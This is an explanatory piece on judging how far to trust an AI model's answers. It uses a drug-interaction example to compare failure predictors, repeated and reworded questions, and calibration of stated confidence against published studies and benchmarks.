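Evaluators can train a second model, called an assessor, on past successes and failures to estimate the chance of success on each new question, instead of choosing a class by hand. They often judge an assessor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the system got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Scoring questions only by whether the drug is rare would give 0.86 on the invented medicines test.

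Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built an assessor from difficulty estimates. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5. From these ratings and one for how hard the answer is to guess, the assessor learned to predict which questions each of 15 language models got right. The researchers compared it with a fine-tuned language model that read the question text, and with a simpler assessor that averaged numerical representations of the words. The table gives average AUROCs over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

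| Assessor's input | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 19 features | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The average score alone has an AUROC of 0.5 in every column, because it gives every question the same chance of a correct answer. All three assessors did worse on unfamiliar questions, and the simplest did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. The ratings-based assessor held up best, but mainly for models that answer without long reasoning. For OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. This drop is a concern because current leading models reason at length.

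An AUROC of 0.75 would be only modestly useful to the medicines company. Suppose the company sent a pharmacist the 50 questions, out of 500, that the assessor rated riskiest. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, those 50 would include about seven of the 20 failures. The success rate on the other 450 questions would be about 97%, barely above the original 96%.

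Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on the same method after its publication in *Nature*, reports that the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Those two models got 71% and 68% of the original questions right, so always predicting success would have been about 70% accurate for them. For an assistant that is right 96% of the time, always predicting success would be 96% accurate but would not help a user decide which answers to doubt.

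Assessors can also fail when questions require a different kind of thinking. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained assessors for six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia questions. Their AUROC was 0.76 to 0.85 on other trivia questions, but 0.58 to 0.72 on the birth years of notable people and 0.56 to 0.60 on mathematical word problems.

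They also read the model's internal activations after it had processed a question but before it began to answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to get right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference as a direction. A new question's score is its position along this direction. Trained on the same trivia, this method did better than the assessors on birth years (0.68 to 0.83). It also did well on simple arithmetic, where most of the assessors were worse than guessing, but on word problems it did no better than the assessors (0.50 to 0.60). A predictor trained on factual questions may therefore help if the assistant can recall a documented interaction between the two drugs, but these results give little reason to trust one if the assistant has to work out the effect from how each drug acts.

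A user might instead ask a leading AI model how likely the assistant is to be right. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, tested something similar for a prediction competition. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 how accurate various named AI systems would be on a benchmark and how hard each question was. On four of five large benchmarks, its accuracy estimates accounted for 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings accounted for only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. The fifth, a set of fact-recall questions, was an exception. In simulations of the competition, forecasts made before any graded answers were available had an error of 0.250 without Claude's help, 0.221 with its accuracy estimates and 0.244 with its difficulty ratings. Asking a model may therefore give the user little more than another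 estimate of the assistant's average accuracy.

### Agreement between models

Researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab train several slightly different models and check whether they represent an input consistently, according to MIT's *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* (2024). Each model turns the input into a list of numbers that gives its position in an abstract space. These positions can't be compared directly because each model arranges its space differently, so one may put cats where another puts dogs. Instead, the researchers check which of a set of reference points they consider reliable are closest to the input in each model. If the same reference points are closest in every model, the researchers treat the models' representation of the input as reliable.

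*Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) reports that checking whether several models agree on an input's neighbours identified reliable representations better than other methods. The tests used standard image collections, and sorting photographs is very different from answering a question about drug interactions. Training several large models is also expensive, and models that learned from the same mistaken textbook could agree on the neighbours and still give the wrong answer.

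Comparing the answers of existing models takes fewer resources. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that when a single model keeps giving the same answer, different models' answers disagree more in meaning if that answer is wrong. So a second model can expose some errors that the first would repeat.

### Testing a predictor before relying on it

The company's 20 failures are too few to be much help in building any of these predictors. If it bought or borrowed a predictor, it could test it with a version of what Chan calls a prediction evaluation, in which someone sees the results of one set of tests, forecasts the results of a separate set without being able to run it, and is graded on the forecasts. Chan suggests that a developer who does little better than 50% on yes-or-no forecasts probably doesn't understand how its results generalise. Because the assistant is nearly always right,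 forecasting a right answer every time would score well above 50%, so the company should instead grade how well the forecasts rank the questions by their chance of a wrong answer.

The separate set should include unfamiliar kinds of question. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, estimate the chance that each output of a classifier is correct, then average the estimates to check whether accuracy has dropped on a user's unmarked data. They warn that nobody can ensure that such estimates match the real success rates without assumptions about how the user's data differ from the test data. On images from new times and places, their method detected every accuracy drop of more than three percentage points. From a result like that, a pharmacy chain could learn that the assistant is less accurate for its customers than the test suggested, but not which customers got wrong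 answers.

### Whether a track record justifies belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a user who has settled on a class and a rate is entitled to believe the answer. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people trust a thermometer because its readings have been right before, even if they don't know how it works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, extend the idea to computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. On their view, computational reliabilism, a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's results if there is good reason to think the simulation is reliable. The reasons can come from checks of the software and its results, tests of how robust the results are, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

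By this standard, 446 right answers to 450 questions about common drugs are strong initial evidence of reliability, while 34 out of 50 on rare drugs are not. But reliabilists have to say which process produced the answer. If the question was about a rare drug, the process could be "answering questions about medicines", which is right 96% of the time, or "answering questions about rare drugs", which is right 68% of the time. Both describe what the assistant did. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is the reference class problem again, so we can't use reliabilism to solve it.

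Other philosophers argue that a bare statistic is the wrong kind of evidence about an individual, however high the rate. The rodeo case comes from this debate. Most people think a court should not make someone pay damages merely because 99% of the crowd didn't buy a ticket, although it might do so on the word of a witness who is right less often. Three explanations are prominent:

- Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, requires a suitable causal connection between the evidence and the fact. A witness reports a man climbing the fence because he climbed it. The size of the crowd has no such connection with what he did.
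- Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the figure for the crowd would have been practically the same.
- Smith (2010), in *What Else Justification Could Be*, asks whether an error would need explaining. If the witness is wrong, there should be some reason, such as bad light or a lie. If the man turns out to be one of the few who paid, there is nothing to explain.

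The 96% fails all three tests, because it would be the same whether or not these two drugs are safe together. But the user also has the assistant's answer, which may depend on whether they are. If the drugs caused dangerous bleeding, doctors might have reported it, the reports might have been in the model's training data, and the assistant might have given a warning. In that case, the answer is like a witness's testimony, and the test score is like a check of the witness's eyesight.

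An evaluation can partly measure how far the answers depend on the facts. Suppose 40 of the 50 interaction questions were about safe pairs and ten were about unsafe ones. Two assistants could both get 42 right in very different ways.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe pairs it called safe | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Unsafe pairs it called unsafe | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All interaction questions | 42 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
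| Right when it said "safe" | 40 of 48 (83%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

Assistant A says "safe" for almost every pair, including the unsafe ones. Since 80% of the pairs were safe, its "safe" answer raises the chance that a pair is safe only from 80% to 83%. Assistant B's "safe" answer is much stronger evidence, although its overall score is the same. A test report should therefore give separate results for safe and unsafe pairs. Even then, Enoch and colleagues' question is about this particular pair, and the table gives the chance only for a class of pairs.

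The case against statistics goes too far if it rules out using them to guide decisions about individuals. Doctors prescribe a drug because it helped most patients in a trial, and few people would call the trial irrelevant to the next patient. Enoch and colleagues explain why courts should care in terms of incentives. If courts punish people for what the rest of the crowd did, each person has less reason to buy a ticket. Drugs don't respond to incentives, so that argument doesn't apply to the medicines case. Smith's argument does apply, but it concerns outright belief. The user could accept it, decline to believe that the drugs are safe, and still use the 68% to decide to call a pharmacist.

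A better objection to the comparison with a thermometer is that an instrument's errors are usually regular, while a language model's often are not. A thermometer that reads two degrees high today will probably do so tomorrow, so its owner can subtract two degrees. If it suddenly gives a wild reading, something has broken. In the example at the start, one user in ten read that there was a known interaction because the software happened to pick a less probable token. Nothing had broken, and the error needs no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket. By Smith's test, an answer from such a process is closer to a bare statistic than to a thermometer reading. An error that the model learned from a false statement in its training data does have an explanation, but the user can't tell from an answer which sort of process produced it.

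But irregularity is a matter of degree, and the question-level predictors give a rough measure of it. If nobody could predict a model's failures, every AUROC would be about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues reached 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, so the failures of the models they studied had considerable regularity, but less of it carried over to new benchmarks. Comparing the assistant to an instrument is therefore most reasonable for common drugs and familiar questions, where the assistant also has its best record. For rare drugs, it is wrong about one time in three. A reliabilist would not call that reliable, and by Smith's test a wrong answer would hardly need explaining. Neither view would therefore justify the user in simply believing that the two drugs are safe together.

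## Asking again and rewording the question

Every rate so far has come from answers to other questions. The user can also gather evidence about this question by asking it again, first in the same words and then in different ones. If the assistant says once that the two drugs are safe together and once that they aren't, even a user who knows no pharmacology can tell that at least one of those answers is wrong.

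### At least once, or every time

Evaluators have two common measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. Faghih and colleagues trace pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code, and pass^k to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues on agents that use tools while dealing with users. For a question with success probability *p* and independent attempts,

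pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

For a whole test, evaluators average these over the questions. The table does this for the three assistants that all score 96%.

| Assistant | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% chance on every question | 96% | 99.9997% | 84.9% |
| Always right on 96% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Always right on 90%, 60% chance on the rest | 96% | 99.7% | 91.3% |

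A programmer who can run each attempt against a set of tests needs only one that works, so pass@4 is the useful figure. The medicines user can't pick out the right answer among four, so even a pass@4 close to 100% wouldn't help. In an automated task with many steps, every step may have to succeed. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most such tasks. If it is right 97% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it will fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps.

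A low pass^4 has an advantage for a user who is willing to ask again. Over four attempts, the assistant with a 96% chance of being right on every question would contradict itself on about 15% of questions, and almost all of its errors would show up as contradictions. The assistant that always fails the same questions would never contradict itself, so asking again would not reveal its errors.

Evaluators can estimate pass^4 more precisely by making more than four attempts. If five of six attempts at a question are right, four attempts picked at random from the six will leave out the failure one time in three, so the estimate of pass^4 for that question is 33%, while pass@4 is 100%.

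### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Kelly and colleagues measured this kind of consistency in current models with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 elementary prompts. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A model attempts each prompt four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are right.

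The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. They passed an average of 85.8% of families (range 80.5% to 92.4%), although each solved every family at least once. The weakest model passed 18.6%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. If each answer had had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). If all its errors had fallen in families where it got every answer wrong, it would have passed 97.8%. The actual figure is much closer to 97.8%, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families.

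Like other sets chosen to provoke failures, the exam doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate seed question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. The scores also don't show that people would do better under the same rule. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the seed questions, below the best models' single-attempt scores.

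Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, so at most 27% came from the text-only prompts, which Rojas counts as 228 of the 544. A typed question about two drugs avoids visual errors but is open to others, because it requires expert knowledge and the exam tests skills that don't.

### The same question on different days

A user who asks again next week may also get a different answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID. One of the five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and however the question was worded.

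They found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also repeatedly presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking again may not expose errors like these, because a chatbot can give the same outdated figure every day. A change between days can also be correct, for example if a new safety warning about one of the drugs has come out.

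The study can show that such failures happen, but its 22 questions are too few to estimate their rate reliably. The studies of rewording are more useful for that.

### Putting it in other words

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which ask for facts, and GSM8K and MATH-500, which ask for solutions to math problems. A language model wrote the new wordings, and automated checks removed near-copies and any that seemed to change the meaning. People who judged about 1,250 pairs of wordings agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero so that nearly all the variation in answers would come from the wording.

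Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst case, a model's results conflicted between wordings on 48% of questions. The result for the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings on up to 23% of questions. Qwen-3 1.7B reached that 23% on TruthfulQA, yet both sets of results had the same accuracy because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

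On the factual benchmarks, a switch from a wrong answer to a refusal also counts as a conflict, so those figures are higher than they would be if only contradictions counted. GSM8K is a cleaner comparison, and accuracy on it is closer to that of the medicines assistant. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the original GSM8K questions right, but its results conflicted on 15%.

All 13 models also did worse on average on the reworded GSM8K problems, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The published wordings may have been in their training data, or rewording may have made some problems harder to follow. If training data is the cause, published scores are slightly higher than the accuracy users will get, because users write their own questions.

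In their October follow-up study, Faghih and colleagues measure this variation. They define the accessibility *A* of a question as the probability that the model correctly answers a randomly chosen equivalent wording of it, and estimate it as the share of tested wordings the model gets right. They call a question reliable if the model gets every wording right, brittle if it gets only some right, and absent if it gets none. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of *A* over all the questions in a test.

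With five wordings, the two measures of repeated success become

Access@5 = average of 1 − (1 − *A*)⁵

Reliable@5 = average of *A*⁵

If a model answers 80% of the wordings of a question correctly, it has a 99.97% chance of getting at least one of five wordings right but only a 33% chance of getting all five right. Two models with the same average can therefore differ a lot. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, yet Llama-3 was 10 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

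The study covered six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each and typically seven to ten wordings per question. The table gives medians across the models for five of them, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100%. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. The last column shows the share of questions for which the recorded mark was the opposite of the model's usual result, such as a pass on a question it failed in most wordings.

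| Benchmark | Right on original wording | Reliable | Brittle | Absent | Mark opposite to usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 55.0% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 37.0% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 23.5% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 23.6% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 19.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The brittle shares are high partly because a single failure makes a question brittle. The human checks suggest that about 2% of the new wordings changed the meaning. At that rate, 15% of questions with eight new wordings would include a faulty one. Not every faulty wording would change the result, so this explains only part of the 55% on TruthfulQA. The limited number of wordings also makes the brittle shares too low, since testing more can turn a reliable or absent question into a brittle one but never the reverse.

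Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The newest was GPT-5.4-Mini. Larger models are generally more consistent. In the July study, conflicts on GSM8K fell from 48% of questions for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 16% for the largest. Today's leading models are probably more consistent than the table suggests, though *Humanity's First Exam* shows that they are not fully consistent.

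Longer reasoning doesn't always make answers more reliable. When Faghih and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of six Qwen-3 models, the average share of questions answered reliably rose by about eight percentage points on GSM8K but fell by 11 on MMLU. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only three points.

### Rewording against repeating

A user with time for only a few more attempts must choose between repeating the question and rewording it. The October study compared the two using four models and about 400 questions. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeats. In the one exception, the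 model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for its answers to differ in correctness.

Asking a question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in one wording, lowered the chance of getting five right answers by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points and raised the chance of getting at least one by 1.1 to 9.7 points. A pass^k figure from repeats of one wording therefore overstates how consistently users who phrase things in their own way will get right answers.

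The medicines company could measure this without collecting more answers by asking 250 of its questions in two wordings each instead of asking all 500 once. On the benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this method estimated the share of questions right in both wordings to within five points for every model. On TruthfulQA, which has 471 questions, the estimates were that close for only about half the models, so a test of 500 questions is near the lower limit for this method.

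### What agreement shows

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, "safe" and "not safe", and that the assistant gives the same one *k* times. If the question is a random draw from the tested population, the chance that the answer is right is

average of *p*ᵏ / (average of *p*ᵏ + average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

with the averages taken over that population. The table includes an assistant that makes both chance errors and fixed ones.

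| Assistant | One answer | Two that agree | Five that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% chance on every question | 96% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| Always right on 96%, always wrong on the rest | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Always right on 90%, always wrong on 2%, 75% chance on the rest | 96% | 97.4% | 97.9% |

For the mixed assistant, almost all the benefit comes from the first few repeats. Five agreeing answers nearly rule out a chance error, but even a hundred more repeats would not expose errors on the 2% of questions the assistant always gets wrong.

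The October study gives a rough idea of how well agreement between wordings indicates a right answer. When the median model got the original wording of a GSM8K question wrong, it got at least one other wording right 64% of the time. When it got the original right, it got at least one other wording wrong 18% of the time. If the medicines assistant behaved the same way on its 500 questions, rewording would expose about 13 of its 20 wrong answers and cast doubt on about 86 of the 480 right ones. The wordings would all agree on the remaining 401 questions, and about 394 of those answers would be right.

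Agreement would then raise the chance of a right answer from 96% to 98%, and disagreement would lower the first answer's chance to 87%. With the rates from BFCL (35% and 23%), agreement would raise the chance of a right answer only to 96.6%. These rates come from other models and subjects, so they indicate only the likely size of the effect.

On some subjects, getting the same answer to every wording of a question is no sign that the answer is right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about things people often get wrong, the median model failed every wording of 23.4% of the questions and got every wording right for 18.5%. Some of the wrong answers to a question may have differed, which a user would notice. But a model that has learned a popular myth may well repeat it however the question is worded. Similarly, an assistant that calls almost every pair of drugs safe will probably do so in any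 wording.

### What disagreement shows

"Safe" and "not safe" can't both be true of the same drugs for the same patient, so if a model gives both answers, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. In the July study, taking the majority answer across rewordings was about as accurate on average as using the original wording alone. Across the 13 models and four benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 3.8. A majority helps only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong on that question, and the user doesn't know whether it is.

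Some questions have more than one legitimate answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves, and proves that no model can exceed it, however large. The ceiling can be below 100% because information is missing, as when a diagnosis depends on a test that nobody has done, or because correctness is partly subjective, as in creative writing. More information would close the gap in the first case but not in the second. Arithmetic and formal proofs have no gap, because the question fixes the answer.

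The drug question leaves out the dose, which the user could add. If the two drugs are safe together at a low dose and dangerous at a high one, "safe" and "not safe" are each right for some patients, and the assistant may have assumed a different dose each time. Asking again with the dose included would settle whether that was the reason. Even if it was, the original answers could still have caused harm. Without knowing the dose, the assistant could have correctly said that safety depends on it.

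### Making the check

For the two drugs, the check could go as follows.

1. Write a complete question, with both doses, the patient's age, any kidney or liver disease, and any other medicines. If the original question left these out, set its answer aside.
2. Ask the complete question in a new session, with any memory feature turned off. In an existing conversation, the model continues from text that already contains its earlier answer, so a repeat there isn't an independent attempt.
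3. Ask it again, word for word, in another new session.
4. Ask it in three other wordings, each in its own new session. Change the sentence and the order of the drugs, but keep the facts. Don't hint at the answer you hope for, as "These are fine together, aren't they?" would.
5. Reduce each of the five answers to a verdict, such as "safe", "safe with monitoring" or "unsafe", and compare the verdicts instead of the phrasing.

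Five answers are enough to catch most errors that appear only some of the time. If the assistant would get 60% of attempts right and its first answer is wrong, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the next four will be right. That chance falls to 59% if it would get only 20% right, and to 19% if it would get 5% right. Trying more wordings would help somewhat in the last two cases, but calling a pharmacist would take less time than 20 more sessions.

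The assistant can reword the question itself and then answer, which is quicker but a poor substitute. Faghih and colleagues tried this with seven models on part of SimpleQA. Six gave more right answers, but several also gave many more wrong ones because they declined fewer questions. Qwen-3 8B's right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, and its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%.

If any of the five verdicts is "unsafe", the user should ask a pharmacist, even if the other four are "safe". A needless call takes a few minutes, while a wrong "safe" could cause dangerous bleeding. If all five are "safe", a chance error is unlikely, but the model may have learned something false or outdated. To catch that, the user needs a source other than the assistant, such as the leaflets that come with the drugs.

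## Whether the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

The assistant also said it was 95% sure that the two drugs were safe together. That figure helps the user only if the assistant is right more often when it is more confident. The published 96% accuracy doesn't show whether it is, because the evaluators counted right answers without recording how sure the assistant was of each.

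### Where a confidence figure comes from

One measure of confidence is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Suppose the model has to reply with one word, either "safe" or "unsafe". It gives "safe" a probability of 0.45 and "unsafe" 0.05, and the remaining 0.5 goes to words that could start a sentence, such as "The". Its confidence in "safe" is 45% if evaluators use the raw probability, but 90% if they count only the two permitted words. In a longer answer, the model could word the same verdict in thousands of ways, so each wording gets only a small part of the probability. If the model reasons at length first, it may give its verdict a probability close to 1 by the time it writes it, even if the reasoning was weak.

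The assistant's 95% is a stated confidence, a number the model writes as part of its answer or when asked. Nothing in the software ties that number to a success rate. Most people still have to work with it, because users of leading commercial models generally can't see token probabilities. For the same reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relied on stated confidence in its tests of 15 models.

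Evaluators can also sample several answers to one question and measure how much their meanings differ. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described a measure of this kind, semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing. In the simplest version, with *P*(*m*) as the share of answers that have meaning *m*,

*H* = −Σ *P*(*m*) log *P*(*m*)

If ten answers about the two drugs all mean "safe", the semantic entropy is 0. If eight mean "safe" and two mean "unsafe", it is 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different wordings of "safe" would count as ten different answers and give 2.30, wrongly suggesting great uncertainty. But semantic entropy is also 0 when the model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

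*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) collects many scores of these kinds, along with scores from a second model acting as a judge and combinations of several scores. Evaluators have to compare whichever score they choose with answers marked right or wrong to learn how well it separates the two.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose the evaluators reanalyze the medicines test using the assistant's stated confidence. The assistant gave 95% confidence on 400 questions and got 392 of them right (98%). It gave 80% confidence on the other 100 and got 88 right (88%).

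Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

Calibration error = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|

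Here the gaps are 3 and 8 points, so the error is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.04. The assistant is slightly underconfident in both groups.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC, introduced earlier for assessors, measures it by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a guide to its tests of AI agents, counts a tie as half a success. The medicines test has 480 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 480 × 20 = 9,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 392 × 12 = 4,704 of them, and the two tie in 392 × 8 + 88 × 12 = 4,192. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (4,704 + 2,096) / 9,600, or 0.71.

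The Brier score combines both properties. With *cᵢ* as the confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

A lower score is better, although some researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. A model's expected score is best when its confidence equals its true chance of being right.

| What the assistant states | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
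|---|---|---|---|
| 96% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0384 |
| 95% on 400 questions, 80% on 100 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.0388 |
| The same, with the figures changed to 98% and 88% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.0368 |

An assistant that says 96% every time is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. It still gets a slightly better Brier score than the assistant that uses two figures, because those figures are too low. The company could correct them by displaying "98%" when the assistant says 95% and "88%" when it says 80%. No such correction would help with the constant 96%, because right and wrong answers all get the same figure.

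The two confidence figures are modestly informative. An answer given at 95% is right 98% of the time, compared with 96% for all answers. The two groups of answers probably do differ in accuracy, because their 95% intervals (96.1% to 99.0%, and 80.2% to 93.0%) don't overlap. But the assistant gave its higher figure for eight of its 20 wrong answers.

### Well calibrated overall, overconfident on rare drugs

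The corrected figures can still mislead someone who asks about a particular kind of drug. The table splits the same 500 answers by how often doctors prescribe the drugs. The overall rates for common and rare drugs are the same as those given earlier.

| | Assistant said 95% | Assistant said 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 378 of 380 right (99.5%) | 68 of 70 right (97.1%) |
| Rare drugs | 14 of 20 right (70%) | 20 of 30 right (67%) |
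| All | 392 of 400 right (98%) | 88 of 100 right (88%) |

When someone asks about a rare drug and sees the corrected "98%", the answer has about a 70% chance of being right. Among rare drugs, confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52). Much of the apparent discrimination in the whole test came from the assistant stating "80%" more often for rare drugs. A list of rare drugs would separate right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.86 by itself. An evaluation should therefore report calibration and discrimination within the groups that matter to users.

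### Confidence in recent AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, all released by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that involve browsing the web and handling files, while τ-bench simulates airline customer service. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

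The study's twelve metrics cover four properties:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, involve the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness: whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.
- Safety: how often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are.

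Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, which leaves out safety, improved only a little. Calibration was one of the better results, with newer models' confidence closer to their success rates, especially for Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models.

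The gain on τ-bench calls for cautious interpretation. For most models, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random would have. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With 26 tasks, a few unusual ones could also change the results.

Some of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.40 if it succeeds half the time and 0.10 if it succeeds 80% of the time, but in neither case does its confidence help separate right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage has become better at reducing overconfidence. That may also be true, but better calibration scores alone don't show it.

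Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the individual results. In late November 2026 its newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not cover models released since May. The most accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 80.0% of tasks but had an AUROC of only 0.54. This tied for the lowest AUROC with an agent that succeeded on 27.9% of tasks. The agent with the highest AUROC, 0.75, succeeded on 74.6%.

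The tracker subtracts Brier scores from 1, so higher is better. The most accurate agent scored 0.81, but it would have scored 0.84 if it had stated the same well-chosen confidence, 80%, on every task. The agent with the best AUROC scored 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the equivalent constant.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to cover confidence in its guide for evaluators, since most agents can't tell which tasks they will fail. It also warns that wrong answer keys distort calibration more than accuracy. An agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. In the medicines test, eight of the answers the assistant gave with 95% confidence were marked wrong. If four of those were right and the pharmacists' key was wrong, the true success rate at that confidence level is 99%.

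### Stated confidence on hard questions

Stated confidence can be much too high when the questions are hard for the model. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited small open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The five main models got 16% to 29% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence calculated from token probabilities on the same questions.

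For these models, token probabilities indicated a risk of error that the models' stated confidence did not. Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of 0.085 by token probabilities and 0.625 by stated confidence. The difference was smaller for Gemma 3 4B, whose calibration errors were 0.497 and 0.783. On easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

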